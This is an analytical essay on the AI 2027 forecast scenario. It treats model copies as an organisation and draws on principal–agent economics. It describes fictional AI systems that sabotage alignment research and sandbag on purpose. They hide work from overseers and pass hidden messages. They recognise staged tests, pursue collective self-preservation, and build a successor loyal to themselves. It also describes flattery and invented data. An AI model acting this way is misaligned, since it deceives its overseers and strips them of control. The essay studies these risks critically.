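# AI Copies as a Company Within the Company in the AI 2027 Scenario

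## The AI 2027 scenario and the terms needed to follow it

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a forecast in the form of a story. It follows a fictional American company through the months in which its AI systems take over AI research. In one of the two endings, they go on to take over the world. The AI Futures Project, which Axios' *First look* (2026) calls a nonprofit AI research foundation, published it on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. His co-authors are Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, who had worked on AI safety and policy; and Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the material in a livelier style.

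The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting from the present and asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (games in which players act out a crisis in assigned roles) and comments from more than 100 people. The scenario describes one course of events that they find plausible, with dates and numbers so that others can check it later. They present it as a prediction and say they hope it does not come true.

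In a note of November 2025, the AI 2027 team explained that 2027 was its most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do the mental work people do), and that its members' medians were somewhat later. Someone who gives 2027 a 15% chance, and every other year less, can still think AGI will probably not arrive by the end of 2030. Lifland's own median was 2030 for one milestone, an AI that does any coding task as well as a top company's best engineer, only faster and more cheaply. In July 2025 the team pushed its median for that milestone back by a year and a half, while keeping 2027 as a serious possibility.

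*AI 2040: Plan A*, published in 2026, describes what the team would like to see instead. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the United States and China strike a verified deal, and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every mental task, arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade. The date matters less here than one might expect, because a reader who thinks 2027 is far too early can still wonder what several hundred thousand copies of a very capable model would do inside a company.

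### The cast and the fork

The company in AI 2027 is OpenBrain, a fictional AI developer invented to avoid singling out a real one. It trains a series of models, each of which does more of the research on the next. With Agent-2, in January 2027, every OpenBrain researcher becomes the manager of an AI team. Chinese spies steal the model in February. Agent-3 arrives in March and codes better than any human engineer. Agent-4 follows in September and is better at AI research than any human, with 300,000 copies thinking at about 50 times human speed. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5. DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, works from the stolen model and stays about two months behind, which OpenBrain's leaders repeatedly cite as a reason not to stop. In September, OpenBrain's tests turn up signs that Agent-4 is secretly sabotaging some of the research meant to keep AI systems under control.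 A whistleblower leaks a memo about the evidence to the press, and the White House responds by setting up the Oversight Committee, which includes government officials and company leaders.

The scenario splits into two endings when the committee must decide whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. In the race ending, it votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 around a single goal, making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins the trust of the committee and then of the government, joins its Chinese counterpart in designing a common successor, and in 2030 that successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the 6–4 vote goes the other way. OpenBrain locks the memory that the copies share, questions isolated copies until their accounts conflict, shuts Agent-4 down and starts a new line of models, the first of which reason in English that people can read.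 Humans stay in control, but control rests with a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials, which AI 2027 treats as a danger too. The authors, who endorse neither ending as a plan, wrote the race ending first and found the slowdown ending harder to write because it had to start from the same bad situation.

### Weights, copies and memory

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Agent-3 has trillions of them. After training, the weights are a file, and AI 2027 puts the size of Agent-3's at around 10 terabytes, which would fit on one large hard drive. Spies can steal a model because it can be copied as a file. The file does nothing until the company loads the weights onto chips and gives them input. Each such run is an instance, or copy. A copy's context consists of its instructions, the documents and messages it has received, and its own working so far. The context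 is lost when the run ends, unless part of it has been saved elsewhere. That saved part is the copy's memory.

Training a model is enormously expensive, but the company pays for it only once. Each additional copy needs more time on the chips but no recruiting or further training, and in practice one loaded set of weights can serve many copies at once. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that OpenBrain could run about 200,000 copies of Agent-3 on 6% of its computing budget. Those chips could otherwise run experiments, and OpenBrain's research is short of computing power for them. Still, no employer has ever been able to quickly make 200,000 copies of an excellent engineer, though the copies would also share any bad habits she had.

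Copies of an agent share the same weights only at a given moment. OpenBrain retrains Agent-2 every day on data that the previous day's version produced, so Tuesday's Agent-2 differs slightly from Monday's. In the slowdown ending, investigators make use of the differences between versions by putting the same questions to frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on.

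Copies with identical weights can also behave differently. Suppose a developer gives two copies the same slow program, and tells one to make it faster and the other to look for faults. The first copy removes a check that takes up most of the running time, and the second reports the missing check as a serious fault. If their instructions had been swapped, each would have written roughly what the other wrote. Even copies with identical instructions can produce different answers, because models usually pick each next word with some randomness.

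OpenBrain's safety team uses these differences to test its models. Each copy's memory is a detachable module that the team can erase or suspend. A supervisor can therefore ask Agent-3 to judge a plan presented as OpenBrain's own, then ask about the same plan as if it came from a competitor, and check whether the judgment changes. The interrogation in the slowdown ending works in a similar way. Copies of Agent-4 that cannot communicate with one another all give the same simple excuse, that their research is too complicated for humans to follow, but contradict one another when the questions get detailed. Having the same weights led them to the same strategy, but they would have needed to communicate to agree on the details.

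The copies normally communicate through a shared memory that many of them can read and write. Today's AI agents keep such notes mostly as text. In the scenario, from Agent-3 on, the memory holds vectors, which are long lists of numbers taken from inside the network. Vectors can hold far more information than text. If a model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of about 100,000, one token carries about 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000), and a model that thinks in text has to put every step of its reasoning into tokens. A vector of several thousand numbers could carry over 1,000 times as much as one token. *AI 2027* calls this kind of reasoning and memory "neuralese". Some memory banks last for one task, while others serve every copy that works for a given person, company or type of job.

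The drawback is that people cannot read vectors directly. They have to ask a model to translate, or study the numbers with limited tools. Much of the plot depends on this. AI 2027 stated in 2025 that no leading company was known to have built neuralese into its best models, and suggested that the gain was probably still too small to justify slower training. It also acknowledged that if the first AIs to automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, misaligned aims will be much easier to notice and the story becomes more hopeful.

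### The Spec, misalignment and capture

The Spec is the written document of goals and rules that OpenBrain trains its models to follow. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are real counterparts. The Spec in the scenario combines a few vague aims, such as assisting the user and not breaking the law, with a long list of specific dos and don'ts. OpenBrain can train a model until it recites the Spec and reasons from it fluently, but cannot look inside the model to confirm that it has internalized the Spec.

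A model is misaligned when its aims differ from those its developer meant to instil. A misaligned model may still behave perfectly well for a long time. Similarly, an employee who follows the expenses policy only because an auditor is present will submit the same kind of receipts as one who thinks the policy is fair, until the auditor leaves. Kokotajlo and colleagues make the same distinction for the Spec. A model can follow the rules because it has come to think that way, or only as far as following them helps it get something else.

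In the scenario, misalignment worsens from Agent-2 to Agent-4. Agent-2 is mostly aligned but tends to flatter. Agent-3 is misaligned but isn't plotting against anyone. It is honest where training could check its honesty, and elsewhere it does what looks good to OpenBrain. Agent-4 is adversarially misaligned, which means that it also works against its developer to get what it wants. AI 2027 attributes these problems to training, which mostly rewards success at difficult tasks and, outside a narrow checkable area, cannot distinguish honest claims from those that only appear honest. The model therefore ends up with whatever habits score best. This mechanism is plausible, and AI 2027 gives some evidence from real training runs in which models gamed their graders. Its account of Agent-4's aims is much more of a guess. The main text gives Agent-4 almost no concern for human preferences, but a footnote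 allows that it might quite plausibly have some.

Three more words come from the study of human institutions. A principal is someone who hands a task to another, as a homeowner does who hires a builder to rewire the house. The agent is the one who carries the task out, here the builder, who knows what is behind the plaster when the homeowner does not. Capture is the process by which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees, like the building inspector who gets all his information from the builders, hopes to work for one of them some day, and passes whatever they put up. (AI researchers also use "agent" for any program that acts on its own over many steps, and the names Agent-2 to Agent-5 have that sense. A copy of Agent-4 is an agent both ways.)

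### A corporation, a regulator's opponent or a hive

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the copies through comparisons that change as the scenario proceeds. By June 2027 the copies of Agent-3 are "a giant corporation of AIs", with subdivisions and managers. In September the copies of Agent-4 relate to OpenBrain's staff roughly as OpenBrain relates to its board of directors, and they also resemble a company trying to evade or capture its regulator. The scenario also calls them a superorganism. By November the copies of Agent-5, connected by a global memory bank, are "a near-perfect hive mind". The word "superorganism" appears in a technical box that details the hypothesis about how Agent-4's goals develop, so Alexander's rewriting may not account for all the more colourful terms.

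These comparisons have different implications for human oversight. A corporation's staff have interests apart from the firm's. They compete for promotion, talk to journalists and leave for better offers, so an owner who suspects a plot can look for an employee willing to reveal it. If the copies are like a hive, none would inform on the others, and setting them against each other or offering one a reward would not work. If the humans are like a regulator, they are outside the firm and judge it by documents that the firm itself prepares.

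People at OpenBrain come to say "Agent-4 thinks that" when they mean the whole collective of copies, and AI 2027 adopts the same usage. It justifies this on the ground that the collective is far more homogeneous than any human organisation and has nothing like the same internal factions. A single copy does not mind being shut down, since that happens all the time in ordinary research. The collective, however, seeks to preserve itself and grow, as do medium-sized subdivisions within it. They do so for the same reasons as companies and bureaucracies, because survival and growth help with everything else they want and groups that don't pursue them tend to lose out to others.

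That last step is in tension with the first. If subdivisions try to expand because they would otherwise lose out, they must have rivals, and rivals inside one organisation are at least the beginnings of factions. The slowdown ending raises a similar doubt about the collective's unity. Locking the shared memory has a large effect there, which suggests that much of the unity came from the memory. It would have achieved little if the copies were one mind simply because they had the same weights. AI 2027 therefore leaves open how far the collective is a company and how far it is a single thing, and the answer determines which remedies might work.

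There are four main views of the copies. The principal–agent view treats them as employees, and the developer as an employer who can't see what they do or what kind of employees they are. On the capture view, the humans at OpenBrain oversee the copies but depend on them for information, and drift into serving them. The single-actor view treats all the copies as one agent acting in many places at once. Sceptics reply that the copies are tools, that they coordinate badly, and that they have no agenda.

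## How AI 2027 turns many copies into an organisation of their own

In January 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain has thousands of copies of Agent-2. The model is almost as good as the best human experts at building and running experiments, but at choosing which ones to run it only matches a scientist at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's staff. Each human researcher directs a few copies and checks their work. *AI 2027* states that large organisations made only of Agent-2 copies do not work very well. It gives no reason, but the changes introduced with Agent-3 suggest two. Nobody had trained Agent-2 to cooperate in large groups, and its copies could pass each other only text.

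Ten months later, 400,000 copies of Agent-5 act almost as one. These are the scenario's figures for the steps in between.

| Model and month (2027) | Copies | Speed of thought compared with a human | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | How the copies work together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2, January | Thousands | No figure | 3 times | Small teams, each under a human researcher |
| Agent-3, March | 200,000 | 30 times | 4 times | Teams under human engineers, with training in large-scale cooperation under way |
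| Agent-3, June | 250,000 | No figure | 10 times | A corporation inside OpenBrain, with subdivisions and managers |
| Agent-4, September | 300,000 | About 50 times | About 50 times | A corporation that OpenBrain's staff can barely follow |
| Agent-5, November | 400,000 | About 200 times by early 2028 | No figure in the story | One collective with a global memory bank |

The speed-up compares OpenBrain's algorithmic progress with what it would be without AI help. At 10 times, the company makes ten weeks of progress in one week, including time spent waiting for experiments. If human researchers would have run into hard limits after five to ten years, a company working 100 times faster runs into the same limits after 18 to 36 days. The figure excludes growth in computing power, which has accounted for about half of AI progress, so a tenfold speed-up in algorithms makes AI progress as a whole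 about five times faster.

Agent-3 has two rows because its place in the company changes between March and June. In March, OpenBrain still needs its human engineers to manage the teams of copies. By June the copies write, test and release code without them, run huge numbers of small experiments every day and report the results up the chain of command. The best human researchers still contribute some judgment about what to try next, and research would slow by half if they left. But when a researcher proposes an idea, the copies often report that they tested it thoroughly three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. Executives also begin to ask Agent-3 how to divide resources and handle the government.

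AI 2027 explains in its footnotes that Agent-3 controls how it uses its own share of the chips. It decides how long to think about a task, how many attempts to make and when to run more copies of itself to get past a bottleneck. This control is a better reason to compare Agent-3 to a corporation than the scenario's use of the word "corporation". In a human company, these would be hiring and staffing decisions, and the board would expect to hear about the larger ones.

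### Why 200,000 copies, and why only four times faster

The number of copies a company can run depends on how fast it wants each one to be. Dean (2025) calculates this in *Compute Forecast* for a model with 10 trillion parameters, or weights, running on inference chips that he expects a leading company to design for itself by 2027. Each chip holds one set of weights, which takes 5 terabytes in a compressed format, and the working context of every copy that uses them. About 11 terabytes remain for contexts, enough for some 440 copies. A thousand such chips can therefore run about 440,000 copies, each producing 45 tokens a second. If the company instead spreads each set of weights over ten chips and lets only ten copies use it, the thousand chips can run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each.

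The second arrangement makes each copy 30 times faster but leaves the company with 440 times fewer of them, so total output falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million. OpenBrain picks something in between. Dean's own averages for 2027 rise from 300,000 copies in the first quarter to 600,000 in the last, which is more than the story has. The story also equates 200,000 copies of Agent-3 with 50,000 of the best human coders, but a footnote assigns about eight copies' worth of computing to each such coder, which would make 25,000. These discrepancies don't matter much for the argument, because OpenBrain is the size of a tech company with about 3,000 employees, and the copies would outnumber the staff many times over on any of these figures.

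In the scenario, all this extra labour makes research only four times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain in *Takeoff Forecast* that the gain is limited because coding is only part of research. They assume that a model like Agent-3 makes coding about 100 times faster, but someone still has to wait for experiments to run, discuss the results and decide what to try next. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with eight spent writing code and two on everything else. Coding 100 times faster cuts the eight weeks to about half a day, but the other two weeks remain, so the project goes a little under five times faster. Their estimate for this stage is five, compared with four in the scenario.

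Computing power for experiments becomes the limiting resource. Dean projects that OpenBrain will raise the share of its chips that run experiments from 14% to 35% over 2027, while the share that runs the AI researchers stays at 6%, because more researchers would only lengthen the queue for experiments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, sceptics argue that finding better algorithms itself takes experiments, so a rapid takeoff cannot begin until the AIs are already smarter than human researchers. The takeoff forecast is uncertain enough that they could be right. A disclaimer added in December 2025 states that it relies substantially on intuitive judgment, and the same team has since published a new model. The scenario gives no speed-up for Agent-5, but the forecast assigns a speed-up of 250 to the milestone that the scenario reaches in November and 2,000 to the one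 it reaches in December.

How much of this a reader believes affects how soon they should expect superintelligence, but it has less bearing on whether they should expect the copies to form an organisation. If 250,000 copies only doubled the pace of research, they would still need to divide up the work, and some would still end up managing others. The people at OpenBrain would have longer to notice what was going on.

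### Training, memory and merging

Agent-3 works with other copies better than Agent-2 does, largely because OpenBrain trains it to. Earlier training tasks gave a single copy some chips and a list of experiments and scored it as if it were an engineer. Once Agent-3 has automated coding, OpenBrain uses it to produce a new kind of task. A copy gets a few hundred chips, an internet connection and some research challenges, and has to make progress on them together with a thousand other copies. More impressive results receive higher scores.

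The copies are scored as a group, so a copy that duplicates another's work or withholds a useful result lowers its own score. Training then adjusts the weights that all the copies share, so what one group of a thousand copies learns can reach every copy in the next version. In a human company, each new employee has to learn how to work with the others, and the company loses that knowledge when she leaves. Agent-4's training tasks involve what *AI 2027* calls giant virtual corporations of copies, which work through long projects, mostly in simulation but sometimes in real AI research.

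Rewarding groups of copies for "more impressive" work is worrying because a group can score higher either by doing better research or by presenting mediocre research well, and a grader who can't tell the difference will reinforce both. In the scenario, Agent-3 already uses the same statistical tricks as human scientists to make dull results look exciting. If this kind of training works at all, it probably produces an organisation that is good at both research and managing its reputation.

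The second mechanism is shared memory. Thousands of copies can read the same store of vectors, which replaces an organisation's files, meetings and informal conversations. By September, neither people nor older models such as Agent-3 can read Agent-4's vectors. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, half a million copies depend on the memory when OpenBrain locks it. With Agent-5, the memory becomes a single global bank. Some copies of Agent-5 do classified government work in isolated clusters after special training to keep secrets, but even these have hidden ways to pass on anything that would greatly benefit the rest of the collective.

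The third mechanism is copying and merging, which *AI 2027* briefly lists among the advantages that a corporation of AIs has over a human one. It never explains merging. The nearest thing in the scenario is iterated distillation and amplification, the method that produces Agent-3. In the amplification step, OpenBrain spends far more computing power than usual on a problem, for instance by running many copies in parallel and keeping only the best answers. In the distillation step, it trains a new model to reach those answers quickly and with less computing power, and the cycle repeats. If 1,000 copies try to fix a slow program and one finds an elegant way to do it, every copy can do the same after distillation. Human firms spend a great deal on manuals and training days to get a much weaker version of this effect.

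All three mechanisms are guesses about technology that did not exist in this form when the authors wrote. The training seems to me the most important, because the other two only help copies that already know how to work in a large group.

### A year of internal history every week

The speed ratio, or how many times faster than a human a copy thinks, also determines how much time passes inside the collective. At a ratio of 50, the copies do nearly a year of thinking in a calendar week. If a committee inspected Agent-4 once a month, more than four years would pass inside the collective between visits. Two months would amount to a little over eight years, which Kokotajlo and Lifland round up to about a decade in a footnote. It is exactly ten years at the ratio of 60 that Agent-4 reaches in the race ending. For Agent-5, they assume an average ratio of 200 over the first half of 2028, which amounts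 to a century of thinking.

The copies read, write and think much faster than humans, but their experiments don't run any faster. Training the new design behind Agent-4 occupies a large part of OpenBrain's chips for about three weeks, during which a copy working at 50 times human speed would get through almost three years of thought. So the copies have a great deal of time to discuss each result before the next one arrives.

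AI 2027 infers from the arithmetic that the collective acquires a history. Agent-4 undergoes "memetic evolution", in which ideas have time to spread from copy to copy, change as they go and compete. The scenario mentions this as one contribution to the drift in Agent-4's aims, most of which comes from training. With Agent-5 it goes further, imagining institutions that rise and fall, new ideologies and several scientific revolutions, all in six months.

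The arithmetic is correct if the speeds are right, but speed alone doesn't show that the collective would change as much as a human company does in eight years. A human company changes partly because people leave and newcomers bring other habits. Every new copy in the collective starts from the same weights, which would tend to pull it back to where the last one started. An odd idea would last only if some copy stored it and others looked for it, or if it entered the data for the next round of training. Both could happen in the scenario, which includes shared memory and constant retraining. Still, the collective's eight years at 50 times human speed might contain less change than eight years at an ordinary firm, and AI 2027 gives no evidence either way.

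The idea also fits poorly with AI 2027's claim that the collective is unusually homogeneous, because groups of people who spend a century developing new ideologies usually end up disagreeing about them.

### Aims that belong to the collective

The central claim in this part of the scenario is about where the wish to survive lies. Training directly rewards some of the drives that copies of Agent-4 have, such as writing code that works, finding problems quickly and not wasting computing power. Others, including curiosity and a drive to gain power, arise without anyone asking for them. AI 2027 defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals, which for a copy doing research might just mean getting more chips.

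AI 2027 also describes how a useful step can become a goal in itself. At first the model gathers information and resources to be a more helpful assistant, and it works through that reasoning each time. The reasoning uses computing power and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes it until the model simply gathers resources. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* treats this as one hypothesis among several. In others, the model adopts the written Spec, the developers' actual intentions, a distorted version of either, or the goal of getting a high score for its own sake.

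AI 2027 does not list self-preservation among an individual copy's drives, because a copy that resisted being shut down would only interfere with the work. It attributes that drive to the collective and its medium-sized subdivisions, because survival serves a group's other aims and groups that neglect it lose out.

Suppose 4,000 copies look after OpenBrain's system for testing new models. One copy fixes a bug, leaves a note in the shared memory and shuts down. Another picks up the note, so the first copy's shutdown doesn't set back its work. Then a managing copy proposes to break up the group and give its chips to another project. That would put the testing system at risk, so whichever copies reply will argue for keeping the chips, as a head of department would. They defend the group because the task needs it, which is the first of the two reasons AI 2027 gives, and not because any of them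 is afraid for itself.

The second reason applies even if no copy cares about the group. Suppose there are ten such groups, and half of them happen to ask for more chips whenever they can. After a few months of internal time, those five have most of the chips and therefore most of the copies. Their notes fill the shared memory, and their work makes up most of the data for the next version. The collective now seeks resources more aggressively, though no copy planned this. The process needs groups that differ, a scarce resource to compete for, and a way for the winners to pass on their habits. The scenario includes the scarce resource, and memory and training could pass on the habits. But it never shows two groups of copies competing, so that part is an assumption.

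It is also unclear what it means for a drive to belong to the collective. In a note to the race ending, Kokotajlo and Lifland list strengthening and optimising the Agent-4 collective among the things Agent-4 did a lot in training. That training may have given the weights a disposition to serve the collective, which every copy would carry. A soldier can be loyal to his regiment in the same way without caring much about his own life. On this reading, a copy cut off from all the others would still try to protect the collective. If the drive instead comes from competition between groups, an isolated copy would show little sign of it. The single-actor view depends partly on which reading is right.

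In the scenario, organising copies on a large scale isn't enough to make them hostile. Agent-3 has 250,000 copies with subdivisions and managers, and they aren't plotting anything. The Agent-3 collective even makes some effort to align Agent-4 with the Spec. The attempt fails for much the same reasons that the human staff fail, because the collective can't reliably tell success from failure and the people in charge won't give up much performance for safety. Agent-3 was also trained heavily to make models more capable and hardly at all to align them, and it has absorbed the company's official optimism. Agent-4 is different because its longer and harder training leaves it with aims of its own and enough self-knowledge to see that OpenBrain doesn't share them.

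### Agent-4 designs its successor

OpenBrain asks Agent-4 to design Agent-5 to follow the Spec. Agent-4 instead sets out to build an Agent-5 that serves Agent-4 but appears to follow the Spec.

Most of this work can be done openly, because research on how to align a new model with Agent-4 is very similar to research on how to align it with the Spec. Agent-4 hides the rest by making it hard to follow, and perhaps by hacking some of the servers it runs on. It deliberately does poor work on the small part of alignment research that might solve the problem or expose it, and on research that would lead to its being replaced by something it had not shaped. It does everything else properly, because the humans would notice a drop in usefulness and train it away. For the same reason, it doesn't try to escape from the datacenter. It will get to build the next model as long as OpenBrain trusts it.

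Agent-4 also has to solve an alignment problem of its own, and it starts out knowing as little as humans do about how to give an AI a particular goal. But OpenBrain has only about ten alignment researchers with access to the secret project, helped by copies of Agent-3 whose judgment they can't fully trust, while Agent-4 has 300,000 researchers who are better than any human and think 60 times faster. Agent-4 can even consider designs for Agent-5 that contain a complete copy of Agent-4, and humans have no efficient equivalent.

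Agent-4's hardest question is what Agent-5 should want. Agent-4's own aims are a mix of drives and rules of thumb, and it can't easily tell which are real goals and which are habits. It postpones most of that question by giving Agent-5 a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. In practice this means gathering power and removing threats, so that the collective can keep growing and work out later what it wants. The footnotes distinguish this goal from Agent-4's own aims, which mostly resemble what it did in training. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare Agent-4 to an adult who grew up in a religion and no longer believes in it, with the Spec as the religion's commandments, and Agent-5 to that person's child, raised without any religion.

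Agent-4 then learns to interpret its own network and rewrites much of it as readable, though very long, code, producing Agent-5. The collective readily accepts this, even though a different model now does the work. If an individual copy doesn't mind being shut down as long as the work continues, as claimed earlier, a collective might not mind giving way to a new model that protects its interests.

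AI 2027 is open about how much of this is guesswork. It says it is very plausible that nobody at OpenBrain would have caught Agent-4, and that Agent-4 might have needed much less sabotage and lying than the story describes. But it doesn't discuss how the copies make decisions together. In the story, Agent-4 decides to postpone the question of its goals, but 300,000 copies can't decide anything until some of them have raised the matter and others have agreed, or until one copy has the authority to settle it. The scenario skips this step, and the omission is easy to miss because the story usually treats Agent-4 as one character.

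### One name for 300,000 copies

That habit starts with OpenBrain's staff, and AI 2027 defends it by pointing to the collective's lack of factions. Its example, the copies' indifference to being shut down, is a stronger argument than it may seem. People in a company fall out partly because each has a career to protect, and since copies have no careers, they lack one common cause of factions.

Referring to Agent-4 in the singular works well for routine operations. Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity. Some copies watch the network for intruders, others attack it to find weak points, and others repair what the attackers find. The attackers and repairers work against each other but share an aim, so "Agent-4 handles security" is a fair description. The singular works less well for strategy, where readers would want to know which copies made the decisions.

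Elsewhere the authors describe the copies and their relations with people through a series of comparisons, most of them taken from human organisations.

| Comparison | What it applies to | What it is there to show |
|---|---|---|
| A scatterbrained employee | Agent-1 | The model does well on short tasks if someone manages it carefully |
| A team and its manager | Agent-2 and each researcher | Humans still set the work and check it |
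| A workforce of top coders | Agent-3 in March | The sheer quantity of labour |
| A corporation with subdivisions and managers | Agent-3 in June | The copies run most of the research themselves |
| A country of geniuses in a datacenter, a phrase of Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei | Agent-3 in June | How much talent the company now has |
| A superorganism | Agent-3 and Agent-4 | The whole has aims and understanding of its own |
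| A company and its board of directors | Agent-4 and OpenBrain's staff | The staff are formally in charge but know little about the daily work |
| A chief executive facing regulation | Agent-4 and the Spec | Agent-4 obeys as far as it must and looks forward to the day the rules go |
| A company evading or capturing its regulator | Agent-4 and OpenBrain | Agent-4 works against those who oversee it |
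| Corporations, bureaucracies and nonprofits | The Agent-4 collective and its subdivisions | Why groups try to survive and grow |
| A hive mind | Agent-5 | Copies with a global memory coordinate almost perfectly |
| A corporate lobbyist | Agent-5 in Washington | Agent-5 gains power through ordinary politics, done extremely well |
| A hands-on manager | Agent-5 and factory workers in 2028 | Humans now take the instructions |

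Over the course of these comparisons, the humans go from managers to a board, then to a regulator, and by 2028 many of them are staff. The change from board to regulator matters most to the plot, because the two comparisons rest on different assumptions. A board knows less than the executives who run the company, but both usually want the company to do well. The board comparison therefore requires only that the AIs know more and work faster than the humans, which would be true of any very fast and capable collective, even one with good aims. A company that wants to escape its regulator has a reason to mislead it, so the regulator comparison depends on Agent-4 being misaligned, which is a much more speculative claim. AI 2027 attaches a warning about anthropomorphism to the comparison with a chief executive, but not to the comparisons with a superorganism or a hive mind.

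## The principal–agent view: an employer who cannot see what its staff do

The comparison of OpenBrain's staff to a board of directors points to a familiar problem. A board can lose control of a company even when its executives are decent people, because the executives do far more in a month than anyone could check at a quarterly meeting. Economists have studied arrangements like this since the 1970s. On the principal–agent view, OpenBrain has the same problem with its copies on a larger scale. It delegates work to a huge, very fast workforce, can't see most of what that workforce does, and gets less than it wanted.

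The view's main attraction is that it assumes little. It requires only that the copies know things the company doesn't and that their aims differ somewhat from the company's, so nobody has to settle whether a model has a mind or hates its makers. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) explains why the difference in knowledge matters more than the difference in aims. A principal who knows everything the agent knows can in theory write a contract that makes even a selfish agent serve her, but an agent who shares her aims exactly can still do the wrong thing if the two of them know different facts.

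### What delegation costs

Michael Jensen and William Meckling set out the costs of delegation in *Theory of the Firm* (1976), which Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls the classic paper on the subject. If a manager owns a tenth of a company and spends $1,000 of its money on a carpet for his office, the carpet costs him $100 and the other shareholders $900, so he buys carpets that a sole owner wouldn't. The shareholders can pay auditors to watch him. He can also spend money to reassure them, for instance by publishing accounts, which Jensen and Meckling call bonding. Some wasteful spending will remain, and they call the loss from it the residual loss.

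agency cost = monitoring + bonding + residual loss

An owner who wants to minimise the combined cost of audits and staff misbehaviour stops adding audits once another dollar of auditing would prevent less than a dollar of waste, such as spending on unnecessary office carpet. A well-run company therefore tolerates some misbehaviour.

In *AI 2027*, a day of Agent-3's work takes humans several days to check. If that holds for each copy, and "several" means three, then checking one day's work by 250,000 copies would keep 3,000 employees busy for 250 days. OpenBrain hands most of the checking to copies of Agent-2. This takes far less human time, but a weaker model then judges a stronger one, and humans read only a small part of what Agent-3 produces.

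*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates the rest of the cost with a gold mine. An employer can't see whether her miner works hard. A good find is worth $2,000 to her and a poor one $500. The chance of a good find is two-thirds if he works hard and one-third if he idles. On a fixed wage he idles, and she expects $1,000. If she instead pays him $100 for a good find and nothing otherwise, hard work is worth the effort to him, and she expects about $1,433.

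Hard work raises the miner's chance of the bonus by a third, so a $100 bonus is just enough if hard work costs him about $33 in effort. An employer who could watch him would pay him that $33 and expect $1,467. This employer pays him $67 on average. The extra $33 is an agency rent, the additional amount an agent earns because the principal can't see everything. Rents matter later because a dispute about AI risk depended on how large they can get.

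Rauba and colleagues argue that AI systems have this principal–agent structure whenever a supervisor, human or model, hands out tasks to other models. Each subordinate has its own context, which the supervisor doesn't see. Nobody can read a model's intentions off its weights, and a model's explanation of its actions may leave out part of its reasoning. A human supervisor runs out of time to check. A supervising model has more time, but its context is too limited to take in everything its subordinates have read and written.

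They also answer the objection that better technology will make everything visible. Their stronger argument is that checking costs something, and costs more as tasks get longer. Their other argument is that there would be little reason to delegate if checking cost nothing, but an employer who could watch the miner for free would still rather have him do the digging.

### Rewarding what the graders can see

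Unlike the miner, most staff have several tasks, and *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, shows why this makes bonuses risky. If a school pays its teachers by test results, they will spend less time on whatever the test leaves out. The two kinds of work compete for the same hours, so rewarding one discourages the other.

Suppose a copy of Agent-3 has 100 hours of thinking to divide between getting results (r hours) and checking whether they are true (c hours). The graders see all the results but can confirm only a fifth of the checking, so the copy's score is r + 0.2c. Since the hours add up to 100, the score equals 20 + 0.8r, and the copy scores highest by checking nothing. Suppose also that the research is worth r × c to OpenBrain, because unchecked results are useless to it. The research would then be worth 2,500 with an even split, but nothing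 with the split that scores highest. A real copy would probably do some checking, since each extra hour spent on results would produce a little less. But it would check less than OpenBrain wants whenever the graders see a smaller share of the checking than of the results.

Agent-3's honesty follows a similar pattern. It passes its tests on well-defined machine-learning questions, but on politics it repeats the median view of news sources and educated elites, unless it knows the user thinks otherwise, in which case it agrees with the user. Before honesty training, it sometimes invents data. It does so less often as training goes on, but OpenBrain can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. Agent-4's training is also focused mainly on results.

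Holmström and Milgrom's model does not fit the copies exactly. Their worker neglects the unmeasured task because he has run out of time, but honesty usually takes no extra time. A copy invents a result because a grader who can't check it may score the false claim higher than the true one. This is worse for the employer, because giving the copies more time would not fix it.

Holmström and Milgrom's remedy is also hard to apply to AI. If a worker would do some of both jobs without any bonus, the employer may do best to pay a flat salary. The closest a developer could come is to stop training hard on tasks whose results it can't verify, and accept a less capable model. OpenBrain instead uses training tasks that reward "more impressive" research.

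### Loyal, or waiting

An employer may also not know what sort of person she has hired. Economists call this adverse selection, or hidden type, and the usual example is a used car whose faults only the seller knows about. For OpenBrain, the two types that matter are a model that has internalized the Spec and one that behaves well while it waits for a better opportunity.

Good behaviour is weak evidence when both types have a reason to behave well. Say OpenBrain puts the chance that a new model is only biding its time at 10%, and then runs 100 tests. A loyal model passes them all, and a biding one slips up once in every hundred on average. If the model passes all 100, the chance that it is biding falls to about 4%. But if a biding model can recognise a test and never slips up during one, the chance stays at 10% however many tests it passes. The general rule is:

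odds of biding after the tests = odds before × (chance a biding model passes ÷ chance a loyal model passes)

If the two chances are equal, their ratio is 1 and OpenBrain has learned nothing.

By April 2027 the safety team has tested Agent-3 and found its behaviour consistent with three hypotheses: that it has internalised the Spec, that it will act differently once its circumstances change, or that it is already plotting. Most people with access to the project settle on the first because no specific evidence supports the others, so in effect they keep the view they held before the tests. The tests are even less informative for Agent-4. OpenBrain stages temptations for it, such as telling it that the employee who monitors its work is on sick leave, but Agent-4 can distinguish them from its daily work because they are shorter and simpler.

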